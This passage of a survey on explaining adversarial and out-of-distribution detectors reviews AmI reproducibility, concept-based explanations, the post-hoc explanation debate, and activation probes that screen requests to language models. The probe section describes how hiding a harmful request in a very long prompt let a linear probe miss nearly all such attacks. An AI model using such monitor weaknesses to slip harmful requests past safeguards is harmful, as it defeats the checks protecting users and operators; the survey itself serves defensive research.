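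Ma and Ye (2025) reran the published code in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They focused on β, a setting that controls how much AmI strengthens a neuron. The code multiplies the neuron's activation by 2.15 − exp(−*x*/β), where *x* measures how active the neuron is. If *x* is 6, the factor is 1.25 with the default β of 60 and 1.68 with a β of 8. The table shows the share of adversarial images that AmI detected. The patch and glasses attacks each have two versions, with different target identities.

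| Attack | Original paper | Re-test with β = 60 | β that reproduced the original figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Printed glasses | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| Fast method | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterative method | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the original results came from tuning β. The matching figures are weak evidence for this, because a smaller β generally makes AmI flag more images, so some value of β would probably reproduce almost any detection rate. Tao and colleagues say they chose a β of 60 using 100 ordinary images, but other people who tried that setting didn't get the published results. Users can't pick a different β for each attack, because they don't know which attack to expect.

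The re-test also included 6,705 images from another attack, with β set to 5. AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the face network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network still got right. Ma and Ye stress the perfect detection rate and don't discuss these false alarms. They also criticise the original evaluation for overlooking false alarms, although Tao and colleagues had reported them for two sets of faces.

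The verdict on one adversarial face also changed with the software library. AmI raised an alarm when it ran in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, but not in Caffe, an older one. Ma and Ye say that the operating system matters as well, but they list only four to six images for each combination of system and library. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, appear to give the same four Caffe results for Windows that Ma and Ye's later paper gives for Linux. The effect of the operating system is therefore unclear. An auditor can't rely much on the reason behind a verdict if the verdict on the same face can change with the software library.

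### Recent tests

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applies similar explanations to network traffic from connected devices. It trains a detector on SHAP scores from an intrusion detection model and compares the ten most important features in clean and adversarial samples. An analyst may find this comparison easier to use than a grid of unnamed units because features of network traffic usually have names, but a trained model still makes the decision.

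*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) studied a network that identifies types of radio signal. As the adversarial perturbation grew, the Shapley values fell and more of them changed from positive to negative, which supports the idea that attacks disturb explanations. But the paper calls direct SHAP analysis impractical for signals received in real use because their correct labels are uncertain.

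*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on one attack and tested it on four others without retraining. It reports that detection remained strong. As its title suggests, the evidence comes from the responses of vision-language models, and a trained detector again decides whether an image is adversarial.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains classifiers that combine many predictions, each based on a random part of the input. If an attacker changes no more than a set number of features, the method can guarantee that at least some of the changed features will be among those it lists as most important. For example, if an attacker changed three words in a review, the guarantee might be that at least two of them are among the ten most important words. A person could then look for odd words among those ten. This wouldn't help much with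 the fast method, which changes almost every pixel of an image.

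## Explaining an existing detector through concepts

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses concepts to explain an existing detector's decisions without changing the detector. A concept here is a direction in the classifier's activations that represents something a person can name, such as fur. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, used concepts to raise alarms.

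Choi and colleagues say that researchers had hardly explored how to explain out-of-distribution detectors or build interpretable ones. They believe theirs is the first method to explain such a detector in a way people can understand. They may be right about this kind of detector, but related work already existed on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag anything unusual. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) highlighted the features behind such detectors' decisions and compared them with the pixels that were actually abnormal. Every detector in the study relied on the wrong cues at least some of the time, like the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

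### Rebuilding a layer from concept scores

Choi and colleagues explain five detectors, none of which needs a separate network. The simplest is MSP (maximum softmax probability), which flags any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Lukina and colleagues used the same kind of confidence rule for comparison. ODIN and Generalized ODIN build on this idea. The Energy detector combines the raw scores of all the classes, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's activations are from those typical of each class.

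The MSP rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't show why the classifier gave a particular photograph a low probability. Most of what needs explaining is therefore inside the classifier.

The method splits the classifier in two at a late layer. At each position in the image grid, this layer has one activation per feature map. Each concept has one weight per map, and its score at a position is the weighted sum of the activations there. For example, activations of 2, 1 and 2 with weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8 give a score of 1.2 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.8.

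A small network then estimates the whole layer's output from the concept scores alone. The second half of the classifier runs on this estimate, and the detector calculates its score again. If the detector's decisions stay the same, the concept scores must contain most of the information it needs.

Training finds the concepts and the rebuilding network together. The training objective rewards correct classifier answers, rebuilt activations close to the originals, and detector scores close to their original values. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. A person names each one after training by looking at the image parts that score highest on it.

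### Completeness and separability

Choi and colleagues measure how much of the detector's performance survives this process, and call the result detection completeness:

detection completeness = (best AUC through the concepts − 0.5) / (original AUC − 0.5)

The AUC again measures how often a familiar image outranks an unfamiliar one, and subtracting 0.5 removes the score that guessing would achieve. If the original detector has an AUC of 0.90 and this falls to 0.81 with the rebuilt layer, the completeness is (0.81 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.775. A completeness of 1 means the detector ranks images as well as before, and 0 means it ranks them no better than guessing.

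Classification completeness, a similar measure for the classifier, uses accuracy instead of the AUC. With 50 classes, random guessing is right 2% of the time, so the formula subtracts 0.02 instead of 0.5.

A complete set of concepts can still be useless to a person, for instance if accepted and flagged images differ by a tiny amount on each of 100 concepts. Choi and colleagues therefore also measure separability, which is high when the average concept scores of accepted and flagged images are far apart relative to how much the scores vary within each group.

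### Different concepts for the classifier and the detector

The experiments used Inception-V3, a common image classifier, which identified 50 kinds of animal with 92.13% accuracy. To learn the concepts, Choi and colleagues used about 30,000 animal photographs and 30,000 photographs that showed none of the 50 animals. They tested the results on different unfamiliar images, including photographs of places.

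An earlier method by Yeh and colleagues learns concepts by considering only the classifier. In the comparison for the MSP detector, its concepts explained the classifier almost fully, with a classification completeness of 0.977, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90.1%. But their detection completeness was only 0.774, compared with 0.960 for concepts that took the detector into account. The other detectors showed the same pattern on the photographs of places.

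| Detector | Detection completeness, concepts learned for the classifier only | Detection completeness, concepts learned for the detector as well |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is expected, because the earlier method never used the detector's scores or any unfamiliar images. The low figures are more useful to an auditor because they show that a good explanation of a classifier can leave out much of what its detector responds to, even when the detector is as simple as MSP.

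The separability results are harder to interpret. The published figure is the relative improvement over the earlier concepts, so those concepts should score 0, but the table gives them 0.694 for MSP. The new concepts score 2.756.

The aims also conflict. Rewarding separability more strongly made the concepts less complete and less coherent, meaning that fewer parts of images matched each concept closely. Choi and colleagues warn that users can then hardly tell what a concept means. So the concepts that best separate accepted images from flagged ones may be the hardest to name.

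### The collie example

Choi and colleagues found that two concepts, which they named "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face", mattered most to the Energy detector for images that the classifier labels "collie". They ranked the concepts with a version of the Shapley value, the measure of average contribution that Fidel and colleagues applied to units. They also averaged the concept scores of normal collie photographs to get a profile for comparison.

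One photograph came from the collection of places, so the detector should have flagged it. The classifier labelled it a collie, and the detector accepted it. The photograph scored as high for "furry dog skin" as a normal collie, and Choi and colleagues say that the image shows this feature. They call such errors understandable mistakes. If the photograph contains a dog, one could also argue that the detector was right and the label "unfamiliar" was wrong.

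In another case, the classifier labelled a horse as a collie and the detector flagged the image. This counts as a false alarm because horses are one of the 50 known classes, although it would have been useful to anyone relying on the classifier. The horse's concept scores didn't match the collie profile and were also unusual for a horse. Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training images, such as black and white ones. A developer could act on this advice but wouldn't have arrived at it from the detector's score alone.

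They didn't test whether such explanations help people. In their appendix, they call a study with human subjects "the ultimate way to evaluate the effectiveness of explanations" but leave it to others. They argue that such a study would be harder for a detector than for a classifier, because users would have to judge whether an image fits the whole range of normal images after seeing only a few examples. This seems right, but without such a study, the claim of practical usefulness rests on examples the researchers interpreted themselves.

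### Applying the method to a detector network

The same procedure should work on a detector network in principle. A developer could rebuild the activations that Metzen and colleagues' detector subnetwork takes as input, then run the subnetwork on the rebuilt version. Choi and colleagues describe their method as suitable for black-box detectors, but training the concepts involves calculating how the detector's score changes with the rebuilt activations, so the developer would probably need the detector's weights or a good substitute for them.

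FACER would be harder to explain through concepts because it reads sums from many layers. If a developer rebuilt only a late layer, the detector would still receive the unchanged sums from earlier layers. Completeness could then be high even if the concepts explained very little.

Naming the concepts is a bigger problem. People understand "furry dog skin" because they can see fur, but a concept that helps to detect an adversarial perturbation may match parts of images that look ordinary, and a flipped bit may not correspond to anything in the image. So the method could show that a detector network relies on 20 directions in a layer without anyone being able to say what most of them mean. The developer would also need examples of the faults to learn the concepts.

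### What high completeness leaves open

Completeness is an average over many images, so it doesn't guarantee that the explanation of any one alarm is right. Suppose two familiar images score 0.9 and 0.3, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The familiar image scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. If rebuilding the layer swaps the scores of the two familiar images, the AUC is still 0.75, so the completeness is a perfect 1. But if scores below 0.4 trigger an alarm, the original detector flags the second familiar image, while the version that uses concepts flags the first.

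Choi and colleagues penalise differences on individual images during training, which makes such a large swap unlikely. They also show that histograms of the scores look similar before and after rebuilding. But the histograms in this example would be identical despite the swap, so similar histograms don't rule out disagreements on single images. A developer can check by running both versions on the image in question, and should discard the explanation if the verdicts differ.

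Even when the verdicts agree, the rebuilding network may use the concept scores in ways that their names don't suggest. It has 500 hidden units. The standard Inception-V3 has 2,048 feature maps in this layer, so if the network rebuilds each position separately, it has about

100 × 500 + 500 × 2,048 = 1,074,000 weights.

The MSP rule has no weights of its own, but the explanation adds about a million. A small difference in the "furry dog skin" score could carry information about something else, which the network then restores.

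The name may also be wrong, because it is one person's interpretation of a few pictures. Somebody else might have called the concept "brown and white texture" instead of "furry dog skin". The names of the concepts that Hu and colleagues took from CLIP may be wrong too.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

These problems are part of a wider dispute about explaining opaque models after training. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models instead. She says an explanation that matched the original model exactly would make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't trust it or the model.

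Rudin's argument is strongest where the explanation and the original model agree. She gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, although the model never uses race. Similarly, a concept-based version of a detector could give the same verdict as the original for a reason the original doesn't use. Rudin also says that people who add an explanation have two models to troubleshoot rather than one.

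A partial explanation can be true even if it can't replace the model, so the claim that explanations must be wrong seems too sweeping. For example, "the score was below the limit" is a true account of an MSP alarm, though it omits nearly everything the classifier did.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1% in performance. Geissler and colleagues' decision tree beat three small networks, which supports her view for hardware and camera faults. Her remedy is harder to apply to the detectors that Choi and colleagues studied. One of them, MSP, is already a simple rule, so a developer would have to replace the image classifier it relies on with an interpretable one. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define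 in computer vision.

Explanations can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the classifier. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the tests.

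The result counts against particular methods, not all explanations, but it does show that a sensible-looking picture is poor evidence that an explanation is accurate. Choi and colleagues' concepts have to reproduce the detector's scores, which is a stricter requirement than looking plausible. This requirement doesn't test whether the names given to the concepts are accurate.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a known defect. They trained classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. In a study with 200 people, they told only some participants about the possible cues. None of the three explanation methods helped the uninformed participants. Only a concept-based method helped the informed participants, and only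 when the cue was visible.

That method tests concepts the user supplies, whereas Choi and colleagues' method finds its own and so might do better with cues nobody suspects. But somebody still has to recognise the cue in a set of image patches, and could easily overlook a slight blur. The general conclusion is also open to dispute, since *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and concludes that some may be able to reveal unknown cues.

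Explanations are especially problematic when the person giving them has something to gain. Bordt and Raidl (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations in such cases are too ambiguous to meet legal demands for transparency. A carmaker that had to explain a missed alarm after an accident could try different layers and numbers of concepts, then present the most favourable result. High completeness wouldn't rule this out, because several sets of concepts can be nearly complete. For the Energy detector, Choi and colleagues report completeness of 0.965 and 0.943 under two training settings.

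Defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that it can be useful without being exact. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people rely on those explanations. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The paper accepts that explanations can't reliably expose a model's use of irrelevant cues, and recommends combining them with information about how developers built the system and how reliable it is.

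The radiology result is good evidence that an imperfect explanation can help, but a radiologist can check the highlighted area for a lesion. Someone reviewing the collie photograph can likewise check it for "furry dog skin". A person who gets an alarm about an invisible perturbation has nothing similar to check, and a driver would not have time to check anyway.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it describes. An explanation that describes the model badly may still lead a scientist to a discovery that later experiments confirm. This defence is less useful to an auditor, who needs to understand the model itself.

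### Newer detectors and the regress

Since 2023, several researchers have tried to build out-of-distribution detectors whose decisions can be explained. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) bases detection on how much each concept contributed to a prediction, and illustrates the concepts with example images. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) detects unfamiliar images with a statistical test and then generates a visual explanation. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, look for classifier errors by ranking concepts by how strongly an image activates them. They report that this reduces the false positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9% on a set of satellite images.

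*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) avoids some of Rudin's objections. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that the classifier puts in a different class. The detector's score is the distance between the input and its counterfactuals, which also serve as the explanation. The explanation is consistent with the score because the score is computed from it, but a person may still not see why that particular change alters the classifier's output.

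*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) combines concepts with detection on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a layer's activations with a list of features, only some of which are active for any one image. The paper's detector compares an image's active features with the average for its predicted class. On eight sets of images with unfamiliar content, its average AUC was 0.924 for one classifier, compared with 0.894 for the best alternative. For a second classifier, the two were almost equal, at 0.896 and 0.893.

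The description isn't very sparse. For the first classifier, each image activates 128 features in each of two layers and 384 in each of two others, or 1,024 in total. The published examples draw on the three strongest in each layer, so a reader sees at most 12 of the 1,024 features the score depends on.

The names come from another network, the vision-language model GPT-5.5. Karmacharya and colleagues gave it the images that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to describe what they had in common. They then asked it whether the descriptions fitted new images, and told it to reject a description only if it clearly didn't apply. The descriptions fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, which is some evidence that they mean something. But an auditor would have to trust a network that describes the features of a second network, which describes the activations of a third.

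Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, automatic scores for how well descriptions fitted the autoencoders' features were similar to those for trained models. A description can therefore fit a feature well even if the feature plays no part in anything the network has learned. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on image detectors.

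In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026), a clinical expert examined groups of medical images that activated the same concepts, looking for shared patterns and for images that didn't belong. The strongly activating images shared recognisable features. This makes the concept names more credible, but it doesn't show that they would help doctors handle alarms better.

A developer can end this regress by testing the original detector instead of adding more networks. If "furry dog skin" explains why the detector accepted the photograph, blurring the fur should lower the detector's score, and a developer can try this without trusting the rebuilding network. Choi and colleagues don't report such a test. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes a detector of manufacturing defects that could be tested in a similar way. A map of the important pixels showed that the detector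 relied mostly on the defects themselves, which looked reassuring, but a further analysis showed that it depended heavily on very fine detail. A developer could blur the images slightly and count how many defects the detector then misses.

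## Detectors that read the activations of language models

Chatbot developers use detectors to find harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. These detectors monitor a large language model, which may be working perfectly when a detector raises an alarm, because the problem is the user's request.

Asking a second language model whether each request is harmful can double the computation if that model is about as capable as the first, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They recommend probes, which are small classifiers trained on the first model's activations. The first model computes those activations anyway to answer the request, so a probe adds very little computation.

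### A weighted sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the list has 5,376 entries. The simplest probe takes the lists from one layer and averages each entry over all the tokens in the prompt. It then calculates

score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅₃₇₆*z*₅₃₇₆

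where each *z* is an averaged activation and each *w* is a weight learned from prompts that people or programs have labelled harmful or harmless. The function σ turns the score into a probability. This is a linear probe.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and a user types "pick this lock". The activations are (1, 0) for "pick", (2, 1) for "this" and (3, 2) for "lock", so the averages are 2 and 1. If *w*₀ is −1, *w*₁ is 0.8 and *w*₂ is −0.2, the score is −1 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the probability that the request is harmful is 0.60.

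The arithmetic is about as simple as a trained detector's can be. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could work through the Gemma probe in 15 hours. Each activation's contribution to the score is known exactly. In the example, the first activation adds 1.6 and the second subtracts 0.2. But nobody can say what the first activation stands for, so the probe isn't decomposable in Lipton's sense. Searching longer for its meaning might not help, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that single activations are unlikely to have a special role, so a concept probably lies along a mixture of many activations.

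A reviewer can also break the score down by token, because averaging the activations and then weighting them gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. In the example, "pick" scores −0.2, "this" 0.4 and "lock" 1.0, and the average is again 0.4. The reviewer could therefore see which words raised the score, and could understand those words even if the activations have no meaning.

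This has limits, because the activations for a token also depend on the text before it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, found that a probe worked about as well when it read only the marker at the end of the user's message as when it took the highest values from the whole text. They suspect the language model gathers information about harm at that marker. If so, the highest-scoring token may mean nothing to a reviewer.

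Knowing that a linear probe of this kind averages its token scores is enough to predict one of its failures, even without knowing what any activation represents. Kramár and colleagues tested such a probe on harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of program code, and it missed 99.1% of them. If a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 10 each, and the 900,000 tokens around it score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe rates the prompt as harmless.

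### More layers and shorter windows

A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight, regardless of the other activations. It therefore can't easily treat "kill" as a warning sign when the object is a person but not when programmers write about killing a process, which is harmless. A multilayer probe can make this distinction because, like the other detector networks, it has hidden units between its input and its score.

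Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained a multilayer probe for Gemma with 1,382,147 parameters, which corresponds to 257 hidden units. Their linear probe had 5,377 parameters. For any one prompt, a developer can still calculate exactly how much each activation contributed to the multilayer probe's score, because each hidden unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum. But another prompt may activate different units, so an explanation of one alarm may not apply to the next. Oldfield and colleagues also average the activations before the hidden layer, so the score no longer splits neatly into a score for each word.

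Kramár and colleagues found that changing how a probe combines tokens helped more. Their preferred probe passes each token's activations through a small network. It then uses learned weights to compute a weighted average over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so a long harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. The probe missed 3.0% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

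Each detector's error rates on nine test sets were combined into one figure. This was 6.18% for the linear probe, 2.64% for the probe with windows and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model asked to judge the prompts. Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model.

These combined errors are lower than most of the separate ones because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe with windows missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26.3% of attacks that developed over several messages, and it raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 78 would be correct, even if all the attacks were short.

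A developer could look up the ten tokens that gave the highest score and show them to a reviewer, who would probably find them a useful place to start in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. But Kramár and colleagues introduce the windows to handle long prompts, not to explain the score, and the earlier caution about tokens also applies.

They say their findings have informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini to look for requests connected with cyberattacks. They also recommend combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model judges the uncertain cases. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. In an arrangement like this, more than nine in ten verdicts come from the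 probe alone, without a language model that could give a reason for them.

### Adding products one order at a time

Oldfield and colleagues wanted a detector that could use combinations of activations, as a multilayer probe does, but remain open to inspection. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with the linear probe and adds products of activations:

score = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼₖ*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ*z*ₖ + …

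The sums run over single activations, then products of two activations, and so on up to products of five. The number of activations multiplied together is called the order.

In the example with two activations, the averages were 2 and 1, and the linear score was 0.4. Suppose the classifier also has one product term, 0.6*z*₁*z*₂. This term adds 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2, which raises the score to 1.6 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.83. For another prompt, with averages of 2 and −1, the linear score is 0.8, but the product term subtracts 1.2 and the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.40. The linear probe scores the second prompt as more dangerous than the first, but adding the product term reverses that order.

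Oldfield and colleagues also train the classifier one order at a time. They first train the linear probe and freeze its weights. They then train the weights for pairs to minimize the cross-entropy of the combined score, the same penalty that Metzen and colleagues used. They freeze those weights too and do the same for triples, and so on up to the fifth order. As a result, the classifier works reasonably well when stopped at any order. When they trained all the orders together instead, stopping early gave unreliable results.

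The classifier can therefore use more computation on difficult prompts than on easy ones. The developer chooses a limit, such as 0.2, and the calculation stops as soon as the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. For "Pick this lock", the first probability, 0.60, is between those values, so the classifier would add the product term, get 0.83 and stop. In tests with Gemma, this method was often about as accurate as the full polynomial, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

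A separate weight for every product would be impractical, since 5,376 activations form about 26 billion different triples. Oldfield and colleagues instead build each order from 64 weighted sums of the activations. For pairs, they square each sum and multiply it by another learned number, λ. With two activations, one such term is

λ(*u*₁*z*₁ + *u*₂*z*₂)² = λ*u*₁²*z*₁² + 2λ*u*₁*u*₂*z*₁*z*₂ + λ*u*₂²*z*₂²

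so a developer can still recover the weight of the product *z*₁*z*₂, which is 2λ*u*₁*u*₂. Adding this up over the 64 terms gives the exact weight for any pair. The whole classifier for Gemma has 1,381,889 parameters, almost the same as the multilayer probe.

### Small average gains

They tested the classifier on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, with about 87,000 for training and 1,700 for testing. Many of the prompts were written to mislead a detector. They used four language models with up to 30 billion parameters and trained each detector five times. The table gives the average F1 score in percent. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

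| Detector | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Pairs only | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Multilayer probe | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, five orders | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points and the multilayer probe by 0.09 to 0.71. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance, although all the detectors were tested on the same prompts, which should make chance differences smaller. On Llama, the detector that used only pairs did slightly better than the full polynomial.

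The paper's abstract and introduction give a more favourable impression. The introduction mentions gains of up to 10% over linear probes and 6% over multilayer ones, but these are gains in accuracy for particular categories of harm, with Gemma as the monitored network. The gain over the linear probe was almost 10 points for private information about individuals and for social stereotypes and discrimination. Each category contains only part of the test set, and the largest of many differences is likely to look impressive even if the true difference is small.

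Results on other datasets are better evidence for the polynomial. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations in which only about 7% of prompts are toxic, the linear probe had a precision of 32.8% and flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts, while the polynomial had a precision of 44.4% and flagged 8.0%. The multilayer probe scored between them on both measures.

Oldfield and colleagues looked at some of the false alarms, including a request for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. They conclude that the training data was labeled by a stricter standard of harm than the test data. This seems right, but they worked it out by reading the prompts, without using the products of activations that are supposed to make the classifier interpretable.

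The probes also compared well with language models that Oldfield and colleagues asked to judge the same prompts. With a fixed layer of Gemma, the linear probe had an F1 of 86.9% and the polynomial probe 88.5%, compared with 86.6% for GPT-4o mini and 76.9% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content. Only the probes had trained on labels from the same collection as the prompts, so the comparison favours them, and none of the language models is recent.

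### Millions of nameless pairs

The claim that the polynomial is more interpretable depends on its terms. To demonstrate this, Oldfield and colleagues asked Gemma for instructions for making a nuclear bomb and calculated the polynomial's score up to the second order. The score was 18.11, which corresponds to a probability of almost exactly 1. They listed the pairs of activations that contributed most. Pairing activation 4830 with 2483 added 0.005, as did pairing it with 4916. Pairing it with 1960 subtracted 0.002.

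These contributions are exact, but each of the two top pairs accounts for less than one part in 3,000 of the score. If a developer deleted the hundred largest pairs, the score would fall by about 0.5 at most, and the verdict would not change. Gemma's layer has about 14.4 million pairs of different activations, and even the smaller Llama layer, with 3,072 activations, has 3,072 × 3,071 / 2 ≈ 4.7 million. The example doesn't separate the pairs' total contribution from the linear part's, so readers can't tell whether the pairs affected the verdict.

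The calculation also stops at the second order, while the full classifier goes up to the fifth. A developer could extend it to triples, but the list would have billions of entries.

The larger problem is that it doesn't help much to learn that activations 4830 and 2483 raised the score together if nobody knows what either one represents. Oldfield and colleagues admit that the combinations are dense and "lack obvious legibility to humans".

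In one respect, the polynomial is harder to read than the linear probe it extends. The linear score splits into a score for each word, but a product of two averages mixes every word with every other. In the example, the 1.2 points that the product term added therefore can't be attributed to "pick", "this" or "lock" alone. The polynomial's advantage over a multilayer probe is that its weights stay the same for every prompt. Fixed weights could be quite useful if the inputs had names, and Oldfield and colleagues suggest applying the method to features that do.

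### Probes on labelled features

Named inputs usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which Karmacharya and colleagues also used to describe image activations as a list of features. Applied to a language model, it might produce one feature that is active on mentions of violence and another on program code. Another language model again writes the labels. If a probe uses a few of these features, their labels could explain its alarms.

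Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether such probes work as well as ordinary ones. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or grammatical sentences. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers.

They then imagined a developer who tries five standard kinds of probe and picks the one that does best on validation data. Adding the feature probes to the developer's options slightly lowered average performance on new data, and brought no consistent gain when training examples were scarce or one answer was much more common. In separate comparisons with an ordinary linear probe, the feature probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

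Some of the labels were also misleading. One feature recognised places in Italy almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, recognised the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English examples, but a developer could not have told from it that the feature would miss the French phrase.

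Labels could still be of some use. Removing the features whose labels another language model judged irrelevant raised the AUC on changed prompts by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of three tasks. The third task seemed to need all eight of its features. Even then, the probes did much worse on the changed prompts than on the original ones.

Smith and colleagues ran a similar comparison on detecting harmful intent, the most important task here. They used Gemma 2 9B and trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts. The final test used prompts with different sources and wording, including some harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of the text's key words. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this test, and a single feature did much worse. About 20 features were enough to fit the training data but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the final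 test.

Part of the explanation is that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt from the features, its result on the final test was 0.048 lower. If that figure is a difference in AUC, Choi and colleagues' formula gives a detection completeness of about 0.90. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it is not, even a perfect list of features might not give a short and accurate explanation. After these and other negative results, the team gave this line of research a lower priority.

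The features did help reveal a fault in the data. One of the best features for recognising harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent result was partly due to the readable features it was compared with.

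Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. An autoencoder feature that responds to punctuation could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They also found the fault without the autoencoder, by running an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it scored punctuation highest. So a developer who can't read a probe's weights can still collect the passages it scores highest and see what they have in common.

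The interpretability company Goodfire has developed feature probes that detect personal data for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. It argues that tests like the two above may underestimate feature probes, because most use clean labels and data that change little between training and use. This objection applies only partly to those two tests, because Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels and both teams changed the prompts between training and testing.

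### Judges that write a reason

A language model that judges requests can write down why it flagged one. For example, *OmniGuard* (2025) presents a detector that outputs a verdict, the categories of harm and a written critique that refers to a policy to explain the decision. A reviewer can read the critique without knowing anything about activations. However, the critique may not describe what led to the verdict.

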